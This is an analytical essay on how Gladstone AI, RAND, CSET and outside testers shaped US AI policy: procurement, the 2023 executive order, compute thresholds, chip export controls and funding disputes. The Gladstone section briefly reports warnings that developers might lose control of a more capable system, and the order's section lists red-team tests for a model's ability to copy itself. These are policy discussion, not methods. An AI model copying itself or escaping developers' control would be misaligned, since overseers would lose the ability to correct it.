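Most of the evidence that the briefings led to the tender comes from the founders. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited them with preparing that department's leaders long before ChatGPT, but he did so in a press release from Gladstone AI (2024). Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the State Department team already recognised the importance of larger models when he and his colleagues "happened upon" it. The team may therefore have needed little persuasion. ChatGPT came out a month after the tender and would soon have prompted somebody in government to ask the same question, so the briefings perhaps brought the study forward by some months.

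An outsider who persuades an office that a problem exists also teaches its staff how to describe it. If the staff then write a tender in those terms, the outsider is well placed to write the best bid. This can happen without anyone behaving improperly, and in 2022 the bureau may have had few other people to ask, but a supplier chosen this way has influenced both the tender and the work delivered under it.

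### What the rules on competition and conflicts allow

Federal procurement rules encourage officials to talk to possible suppliers before they write a tender. If officials give one company information needed to prepare a bid, they must give it to the others too. Companies are usually barred from bidding for work they helped to define. A general briefing on AI does not fall under that ban, but a meeting in which the company suggested the scope and questions of a future report would come much closer. Press accounts do not identify who drafted the State Department's tender or how many companies bid, and they contain no evidence that Gladstone broke a rule.

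In 2022, $250,000 was also the general limit for simplified purchases, which need less formal competition than larger ones. The contract's price was low enough for the bureau to use the simplified procedure, but it is unclear whether it did.

The department could also buy research without issuing a tender for a particular study. According to HigherGov, a neighbouring bureau awarded up to $149,854 to the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre without competition in September 2022, on the ground that only one organisation could do the work. The same bureau had invited competing proposals for research and support projects through the U.S. Department of State's *BAA 2022-002* (2022). A tender was fairer to Gladstone's rivals than a direct award, but they could hardly make up for the year of conversations Gladstone had with officials before the deadline.

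The rules do not stop a company from recommending more of what it sells. Gladstone urged the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI, and it sold such training. The company describes itself as a for-profit business that earns most of its revenue from government and avoids venture capital and donors. This funding gives it some independence from the technology industry, but also a commercial interest in government concern about AI.

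### Interviews and proposals

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from three countries, cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers. The team also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations. It delivered the 247-page report to the department on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

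Gladstone AI's report warned that people might use advanced AI to carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and that developers might lose control of a system more capable than themselves. Gladstone argued that competition made both dangers worse, because a developer that slowed down to improve safety risked losing the market. The report proposed a five-part plan.

| Aim | Who would act | Main measures |
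|---|---|---|
| Stabilise development within one to three years | President and agencies | An AI observatory, a task force, emergency safeguards, export controls on chips and other supplies |
| Prepare for incidents | Agencies | Training for officials, warning indicators, contingency plans |
| Improve the science | Agencies | Money for safety research, technical standards |
| Make the safeguards permanent | Congress | A regulator with licensing powers, civil and criminal liability |
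| Extend them abroad | Diplomats and allies | A treaty, an international AI agency, joint control of the supply chain |

The most disputed measures concerned training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. According to TIME, Gladstone AI wanted Congress to ban training above a level set by the new regulator and to require developers to get permission above a lower level. It also wanted the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run or modify it.

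To choose the levels, they used an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, the most capable model OpenAI had then released. A simplified calculation shows what this involves:

*chips needed = total calculations ÷ (seconds available × calculations per second per chip)*

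An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. The H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, could in practice manage perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so about 1,100 of them could have trained the model in 18 months. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. If better algorithms halved the calculations needed, about 560 chips would be enough. A regulator would therefore have to track fairly small clusters of chips and tighten its limits as algorithms improved. Gladstone AI conceded that this might eventually make controlling chips impractical.

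### Criticism of the evidence

Gladstone AI asked people at leading AI developers for the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, reported that only five to ten people had answered, a number Harris gave on X after publication. Harris added that 20% was something of an outlier but that people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers. One critic, quoted in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, joked that a Twitter poll would be more representative.

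The question was also vague. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a long and broadly sympathetic review, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether an AI system that swung a presidential election would count. As with nuclear accidents, one year without such an event could not settle much. Someone who had thought annual risks of 4% and 20% equally likely would lower the probability of the 20% risk only from 50% to about 45%. Gladstone AI had warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased, as Egan noted for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

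Mowshowitz already believed most of what the report said about the AI companies, but he doubted that it would convince an informed sceptic. The report quoted three alarming statements from about 200 conversations, and a sceptic could assume that these came from the three most worried people. He wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their employer was unprepared. His request was reasonable because the authors could have published that figure without exposing anyone. They had a good reason to withhold names and employers, however. They told The Washington Times (2024) that they were protecting their sources when they described, for example, AI company staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work.

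Gladstone AI based its argument about the risk of losing control of AI mainly on theory, along with experiments on weaker systems. It acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of whether a future human-level system would behave dangerously or safely. Krietzberg criticised the report for saying little about harms that AI was already causing. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told him that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also real threats. Bader supported its proposals for securing the supply chain.

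### Criticism of the proposals

In Gladstone's example, the strictest tier started at 10²⁵ calculations and covered models the company considered too dangerous to develop for the time being. GPT-4 had used about twice that much computation and had been on sale for a year. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic level for a ban. A co-author replied beneath his review that all the numbers were "solely examples" of how a regulator might calculate consistent limits. The correction was fair, since that disclaimer appears several times in the report. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat any printed number as a proposal anyway.

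Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a ban on large training runs without some outside shock. He also asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe if Congress banned them from publishing powerful models. Edouard Harris replied that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. He argued that a published model cannot be recalled and that users can cheaply remove its safety features. This explains why the team wanted to act before publication, but it does not address Allen's point about the limited reach of American law.

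Mowshowitz also thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation, which are that a government may write rules badly and that large companies may later turn them to their own advantage. He found no explanation of why China would join an agreement designed to limit its access to chips. The report's summary had acknowledged that some of the recommendations might be flawed and that experts should check them.

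### Looking for a changed decision

The report received wide press coverage. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned it and stressed that it did not represent the government's views. When asked about the report, a White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's AI executive order. Biden had signed the order four months before Gladstone delivered the report, so the finished report cannot have influenced the order. The authors' earlier briefings might have, but no public evidence shows that they did.

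TIME asked the department whether it had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors and received no answer. The department may have decided to add it, decided not to, or made no decision.

The bureau began spending on AI in spring 2024. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* offered $2 million for projects to protect AI developers from theft and leaks, including a trial at a company outside the United States. The bureau was already taking questions from applicants in April, less than two months after Gladstone delivered its report. Weak security at AI companies was one of Gladstone's main complaints, so the timing and subject are consistent with Gladstone having influenced the bureau, but the notice does not cite Gladstone.

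Later that year the bureau offered another $4 million in a notice titled *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. This time it cited journal articles showing that AI tools for designing medicines could also identify new poisons. Both notices dealt with AI as an aid to weapons of mass destruction, which was close to the bureau's usual work, and not with losing control of AI.

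The notices are weak evidence of Gladstone's influence because a bureau already worried about AI might commission a report and fund projects without the report affecting the funding. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the report influenced the bureau's spending, and judges the $2 million offer 60% likely if it did and 50% likely if it did not. Seeing the offer should raise the analyst's estimate to only about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the increase will be small whenever the bureau had other reasons to act.

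The department has since reorganised. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a plan by Secretary of State Marco Rubio to merge the bureau with its arms control counterpart and create a Bureau of Emerging Threats. The new bureau formally began work in March 2026 and its remit includes AI, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. In ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, officials said it would focus on hostile states and terrorists using advanced technology as a weapon. That focus covers the first of Gladstone's two dangers more clearly than the second, and nothing public connects the new bureau to Gladstone's work.

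Congress has not created the licensing agency or banned large training runs, so the tender is the best-documented decision that Gladstone may have changed. The founders' influence on it came from unpaid briefings rather than from the report. An internal memorandum recommending that the bureau monitor AI, especially with drafts from before and after February 2024, could show whether officials used Gladstone's analysis or had already made up their minds.

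### What the authors did next

Beall left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that launched the day the report came out. It hoped to raise millions of dollars and see Congress pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, which did not happen. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* complained that a taxpayer-funded report seemed to have also served as publicity for the committee. The timing made that complaint predictable, but it has no bearing on whether the report's analysis was right.

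In June 2024, the Harris brothers turned the report into a guide for Congress that called for licensing, liability and whistleblower protections. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), their next large study, examined how the United States could protect a national effort to build superhuman AI from spies and saboteurs. Prince William County, Virginia, has a copy on its website, but that does not show that officials there acted on it.

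The brothers had also become less hopeful about an international agreement. In 2024 Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that controls built into chips offered new ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty. A year later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, he said that the necessary hardware did not yet exist. Officials who had negotiated with China had convinced him that no deal was possible under current conditions. Mowshowitz had raised much the same problem with the original plan.

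The Air Force has since become a bigger customer for Gladstone than the State Department. Sweetspot's contractor profile, *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, lists three federal awards worth about $1.3 million, with the Air Force as the main buyer. In June 2025 the Air Force also gave the company a three-year contract to apply AI to flight testing, according to HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025). The competition was formally open to all, but only Gladstone bid. The contract allows orders of up to about $5 million, twenty times the price of the State Department's report.

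## RAND, Georgetown's CSET and the Biden administration's AI policy

Gladstone's founders spent a year looking for a government office that would take up their warnings. RAND's AI researchers had an easier start in 2023 because two senior colleagues had recently worked in the White House, where officials were drafting an executive order on AI. One was Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former IARPA director. He had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and had brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House. Buchanan went on to help restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of CSET and gave RAND millions of dollars for work on AI, so critics accused its donors of buying the policies.

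### How think tanks reach officials

Todd Moss believes the most effective think tanks do most of their work quietly. Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works to end energy poverty. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, he recalled that his former think tank produced papers full of regression tables, but that he never saw one while he was in government. Instead he received a stream of summaries, usually a page or less. Most of his policy work now consists of one- or two-page memos, each written for a single official and never published. He wants officials to treat a new policy as their own, and he thinks an outsider who goes public can lose a contact for good.

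Moss tests a proposal with officials long before he announces it. He and Ben Leo helped design the U.S. Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in poorer countries. When they pitched it to Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, he told them it was a terrible idea and explained why. They came back with answers, and by the third conversation one of his staff was suggesting improvements. Moss thinks outsiders have more freedom to develop ambitious ideas, while officials are better at judging which ones are feasible. The proposal changed considerably during these discussions, so it is hard to say how much of the agency was the outsiders' idea.

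He also advises starting from a problem that officials already want to solve. This makes success more likely but influence harder to measure, since an official already looking for an answer might have found one elsewhere.

Timing can matter as much as the proposal. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes "policy windows", short periods when a crisis or discovery makes change possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Specialists who already have contacts and a workable proposal can act when a window opens, as biosecurity experts did during COVID-19. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably opened a window for AI, and President Biden signed his order eleven months later.

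Some researchers bring their ideas into government by taking jobs there. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their outlook, and 80,000 Hours notes that junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government. A researcher who becomes an official can do much more to shape policy than an outside adviser, but must also carry out the president's policy when it differs from the think tank's.

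Most attempts at influence fail. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, as saying that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether governments adopted their policies. Moss calls his failure rate "huge" and compares the work to venture capital, in which a few successes pay for many losses. For example, if each of twenty unrelated proposals has a 5% chance of adoption, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, though on average nineteen will fail.

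RAND's work on the AI order became famous because it seemed to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how often think tanks succeed. Moss's account also comes from his own career, and the Horizon Institute, which interviewed him, places technology specialists in government and think tanks, so both have reasons to believe such work matters.

### RAND's part in the 2023 executive order

Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before he moved to RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist, had worked with him at the White House and had earlier been a program manager at IARPA. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The other witnesses listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) were Greg Allen of the Center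 for Strategic and International Studies and Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET and had also worked at IARPA. The witnesses came from a small circle of experts, some of whom had worked together for years.

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations. Four concerned powerful AI models and the computers that train them, and two concerned synthetic DNA. For AI, he wanted oversight of the chips and of how models are trained and released.

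RAND also advised the White House privately, but accounts differ on how much it contributed. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised these accounts in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the order was signed that RAND had helped to draft it, but a RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, on AI safety and security.

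In 2025 a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*. The spokesperson said RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it. These statements can all be true, since Matheny, as RAND's president, could have left the drafting to his staff, and an "initial recommendation" can be a page of draft text. It is not known how much of that text officials kept.

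### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. Developers had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

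Companies initially had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, nearly five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 required. About 32,000 H100 chips, running at the speed assumed earlier, would take ninety days to do that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its maximum speed, could reach the main threshold in about a month.

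Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order addresses most of the subjects Alstott raised but includes few of the measures he recommended.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports on the largest clusters, and planned customer checks for foreign users |
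| Require developers to secure models, perhaps above 10²⁶ calculations | Required developers above 10²⁶ to report their security measures |
| Have independent assessors review models, with a possible hold on unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results, with no approval before release |
| Create a "safe harbor" for companies to share safety problems | Had no equivalent in its provisions on large models |
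| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines check their customers | Planned screening of purchases, enforced through federal research funding |
| Screen synthetic DNA above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs | Planned screening, but left the length to later guidance |

The order was weaker than Alstott's proposals on the points that would have restricted companies most. He compared independent assessment to the government's review of rocket launches, which can stop a launch, whereas the order only gathered information. The order's cluster threshold was also looser than his. An H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a company needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, or about half as many if the company counted faster 8-bit arithmetic.

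White House officials chose among the options, and they may have rejected the stricter measures or concluded that they lacked the power to impose them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, and a licensing system would probably have needed a new law.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the best public evidence of RAND's influence, because officials could have chosen many other numbers. But White House staff had probably been working on the order for some time when Alstott testified, so he may have learned the figure from them, or both may have taken it from other experts. The lower threshold for biological models does not appear in his testimony. It might have come from RAND's private drafts or from someone else.

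Under the 2011 guidance on government work, even a paid contractor could draft a policy as long as officials determined its content, so RAND's involvement in drafting was not improper in itself. The concern is whether the officials had the time and knowledge to change the draft. They were under pressure to act quickly in a technical field, but they had their own specialists, including Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI.

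### Buchanan's assignment and the chip controls

Buchanan directed CSET's CyberAI project, which studied how AI affects computer security. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes his move into government, based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought him in on loan from Georgetown through an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month.

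The newspaper reported that one of Matheny's main achievements was helping to restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China, and that Semafor had called him one of the policy's "key architects". The Commerce Department issued the first of the restrictions on 7 October 2022, three months after he joined RAND. They covered advanced AI chips and the machinery used to make them, because officials feared that China would use them for weapons and surveillance.

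CSET's influence as an outside body was separate from Buchanan's work in government. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers published studies of China's dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking machines, and some of the studies recommended export controls. CSET's directors also advised Congress in public. *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023), for example, presents ideas partly drawn from the centre's analysis. Officials could have used CSET's studies even if Buchanan had stayed at Georgetown. In the White House he could argue for a policy in internal meetings, see secret intelligence and help settle the details, but he did so under more senior officials.

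The two kinds of influence are hard to separate. In 2020, Buchanan wrote a CSET paper that treated computing power as one of three foundations of AI and discussed export controls as a way to keep an advantage, and he brought that view into government. This does not show that CSET caused the controls. Donald Trump's first administration had already blacklisted Chinese firms such as Huawei, and in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly argued for keeping the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Biden's administration would quite likely have tightened the controls without Buchanan, though perhaps later or with different technical limits.

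### The grants

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, describes the grant that launched CSET under Matheny. The table lists that grant and later ones to CSET and RAND.

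| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the centre | Good Ventures |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support, particularly for security and AI | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | RAND | About $5.5 million | Technology fellowships and research | Inferred from Cruz's total for 2023 |
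| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, a China centre and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Much the same as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

The three grants to CSET total about $102 million, slightly more than the $97 million the Washington Examiner reported for 2019 to 2021. CSET had other donors too. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a $2 million grant in November 2019 for the CyberAI program. But a think tank that receives nearly all its money from one source would struggle to survive without that source.

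RAND depended on Open Philanthropy much less. The foundation gave it about $27 million between 2023 and 2025, while RAND's revenue exceeded $300 million a year, mostly from government. The money mattered more to RAND's AI work. It let researchers study subjects that no agency had commissioned, much as the Air Force's broad contract had for Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter in the 1950s.

From October 2023, the foundation let Matheny spend its gifts to RAND at his discretion, so it did not have to approve each project. This gave RAND some freedom but tied the funding to one person whose judgment the foundation trusted. The October gift arrived in the same month that Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for most of RAND's advice. But RAND already had the April grant and may have been hoping for more.

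### The accusation that donors bought influence

Cruz made his case most fully in a July 2024 letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The White House said agencies had met every deadline in the order's first 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected agencies had filled the gap with IPA staff, whom they did not have to report to the government's personnel office. Citing a New York Post article, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to protect themselves from competition.

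Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Cruz sent similar requests to other agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department. He asked who their IPA staff were and what they did, which suggests that he did not yet know how many there were.

Buchanan's documents do not fit the claim about salaries, since taxpayers reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. Donors were connected to his appointment less directly, having paid for the centre where he developed his ideas and where Matheny, who recruited him, had been his boss. Moskovitz also invested in the AI developer Anthropic, joining its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls, and the Washington Examiner presented this as a sign of a conflict of interest.

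A financial motive for Buchanan's views is unlikely, because he wrote about export controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The controls hampered Anthropic's potential rivals in China, but they also cost American chipmakers sales. Anthropic's support came more than two years after the first rule, so it does not show that the company had any part in making the policy. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

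Cruz makes a stronger point in his letter to RAND about Matheny's membership of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic announced the trust's members on the day Alstott testified, so RAND's president had a formal role at an AI developer while RAND was advising the White House on rules for such companies. Matheny had left the trust by the time Cruz wrote. Anthropic said he stepped down in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. RAND's statement that he had no role in crafting the order is therefore important, though he still ran the organisation whose employees advised on it.

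Other parts of the letter are less accurate. Open Philanthropy was a separate organisation that depended on funding from Moskovitz and Tuna, not the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Cruz called it. He also treated the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, but the tests it required mainly concerned weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. Its clause on influencing "real or virtual events" was, however, vague enough to cause some concern about speech.

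In December 2023, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four colleagues raised a different complaint in a letter to NIST about plans for the new AI Safety Institute to fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their view that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and have not been improved by expert criticism. They feared that NIST would pay for invalid tests or for research that companies kept secret. A small group of experts who share a funder and cite one another would worsen the problem they described, though they did not accuse a donor of buying a decision.

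Politico, as summarised by VentureBeat, described Matheny and Alstott as prominent effective altruists who had worked together in the White House before joining RAND. A former Defense Department official, whom Fox News did not name, claimed that since his 2017 talk to effective altruists, Matheny had deliberately placed people who shared his views in government and at its contractors. Matheny did encourage his audience to take such jobs in that talk, but this does not show that he placed anyone in them, and the official gave no list of appointments.

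The Horizon Institute attracted the same suspicion because it received funding from Open Philanthropy, placed fellows in government offices, and had Matheny on its board. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that interested their funder. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their opinions. Even without screening, a program can favour one outlook if people who hold it are the most likely to hear about the program and apply.

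### The defence

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the law and ethics rules and took instructions only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Biden and Trump had both used IPA assignments to hire AI experts. His account fits the formal terms of an IPA assignment. But conflict-of-interest rules mainly address personal financial interests, and do little about a researcher's loyalty to colleagues or hope of returning to a well-funded think tank.

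RAND defended itself by saying that its researchers had answered requests from policymakers. If so, officials at least decided whom to consult, although they may have thought of RAND first because they had worked with its staff. The Washington Examiner itself raised another defence, that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy similarly explained its July 2024 gift by citing Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

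This last point weakens the accusation that donors changed anyone's mind, but not the concern that they gave some opinions an advantage. Suppose ten equally qualified experts are evenly split on whether AI needs stricter rules, and a donor pays for the five in favor to work full-time in Washington. None of them has changed an opinion, but officials will hear the case for stricter rules more often, and it will probably be better prepared. This influence may benefit the public if those experts are right and the companies on the other side already have lobbyists.

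### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether grants changed opinions by comparing what people wrote before and after they received the money, though nobody seems to have collected this data. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 of 100 funded analysts support mandatory reporting by AI developers, compared with 40 of 100 unfunded ones. If 75 of the funded analysts already supported reporting before their first grant, and the unfunded group did not change, then the grants changed about five people's minds, and the donor's choice of whom to fund explains the rest of the gap. Without the earlier writing, funding would seem to have doubled support.

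Other evidence would show whether a donor was directing the work. Grant agreements might contain conditions, and emails might show a funder asking for a particular conclusion. If researchers had often published findings that hurt the donor's investments and kept their funding, that would suggest the donor was not directing them.

Comparing drafts of the order with RAND's documents would show whether RAND changed it. If the White House had a version with the 10²⁶ threshold before RAND sent anything, RAND could at most have confirmed that choice. If the figure first appeared in a RAND document and officials copied it without asking for alternatives, RAND's influence was large. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists the relevant records Cruz requested, including those of every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June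 to November 2023 and all the documents RAND had given the government since Biden took office.

RAND could publish its drafts at any time. The public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, but confidential advice may stay closed for another seven years. Moss's preference for private memos makes such questions harder to answer, because keeping advice private helps an adviser keep an official's trust but leaves outsiders without a record to check.

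### What survived the change of administration

President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had by then collected some information from developers. It had not finished the permanent rule for regular reports that it proposed in September 2024, or its proposed customer checks for foreign users of American cloud computers. In an April 2024 paper quoted by Cruz, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent measures.

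The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST in the weeks around the order, lasted longer. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said its standards would no longer limit innovators. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by the following spring the administration was giving it new models to review. According to AIP, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had signed the House letter criticising NIST's plans for outside grants, intended to make the centre permanent by law.

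Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described the administration's change of direction in May 2026. Another Fortune article (2026) connected the change to the uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model and growing concern about cyber attacks and critical infrastructure. In June, Trump signed a new order asking developers to let the government examine some models before release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but participation is voluntary. RAND may have made the earlier ideas easier to revive by helping to write them down, but the new models' abilities are a more convincing explanation for why officials wanted to revive them.

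The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations also remained in use after the order ended. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define which AI models they cover. These laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If RAND did propose the number, its advice became part of state laws that a new president could not repeal by executive order. But Congress could override those laws, and a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge some state AI rules.

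Of Alstott's recommendations, those on synthetic DNA have come closest to becoming lasting federal policy. Under the national policy that took effect in November 2026, the government is phasing in customer checks and screening of sequences as short as 50 base pairs for federally funded purchases. Many biosecurity specialists had also asked for these measures, so RAND deserves at most part of the credit.

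The Biden administration issued several export rules, and their fates differed. The Washington Examiner says the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", and 80,000 Hours says the administration rolled back the broad controls, but both descriptions are too simple.

| Rule | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking machinery for China | The Trump administration kept it but loosened the licensing of some chips |
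| October 2023 | Closed gaps that had let Nvidia sell slightly weaker chips to China, and covered more countries | The Trump administration kept it, with the same changes to licensing |
| December 2024 | Added advanced memory chips, more machinery and more Chinese companies | The Trump administration kept its main controls |
| January 2025 | Set worldwide limits on chip exports and controlled the weights of some advanced models | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |

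In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell China the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The restrictions that Buchanan had helped to design were still in place, but officials with different priorities now decided which chips could be sold.

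## Outside testers of AI models for the US, British and EU governments

Officials need to know what a new AI model can do before they decide how to treat it. CAISI, the centre at NIST that continued after President Biden's AI order ended, does much of this work for the United States. It has a very small staff, and a single test for dangerous abilities may need chemists to write the questions, volunteers to answer them and engineers to run the models. Outsiders therefore do part of the work for CAISI and its counterparts in Britain and the European Union, on terms that differ quite a lot between the three.

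Testers influence officials less obviously than the RAND researchers who sent draft text to the White House did. Officials know that someone wants a draft adopted, but a test score looks like a plain fact, and they may not notice how many choices the tester made to produce it.

### Why governments use outsiders

Most testing before release depends on the developers' consent. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since made more such agreements, Axios reported in May 2026 in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and promised in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*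 to work with them on testing its models and their safeguards.

Access is of little use without good tests, which are slow and expensive to make. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that signed a testing agreement with the institute in February 2025, argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would probably still not meet demand. Scale had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold the alternative, but the pace of releases gives the argument some support. R&D World (2026) cited a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's major releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Three developers working at that speed would produce about 22 models a year.

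Governments can still write some tests themselves. In July 2026 NIST started its own testing programme, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It grades models on data that only NIST holds (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme measures how well models perform, not how much they would help an attacker.

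### From a test to a decision

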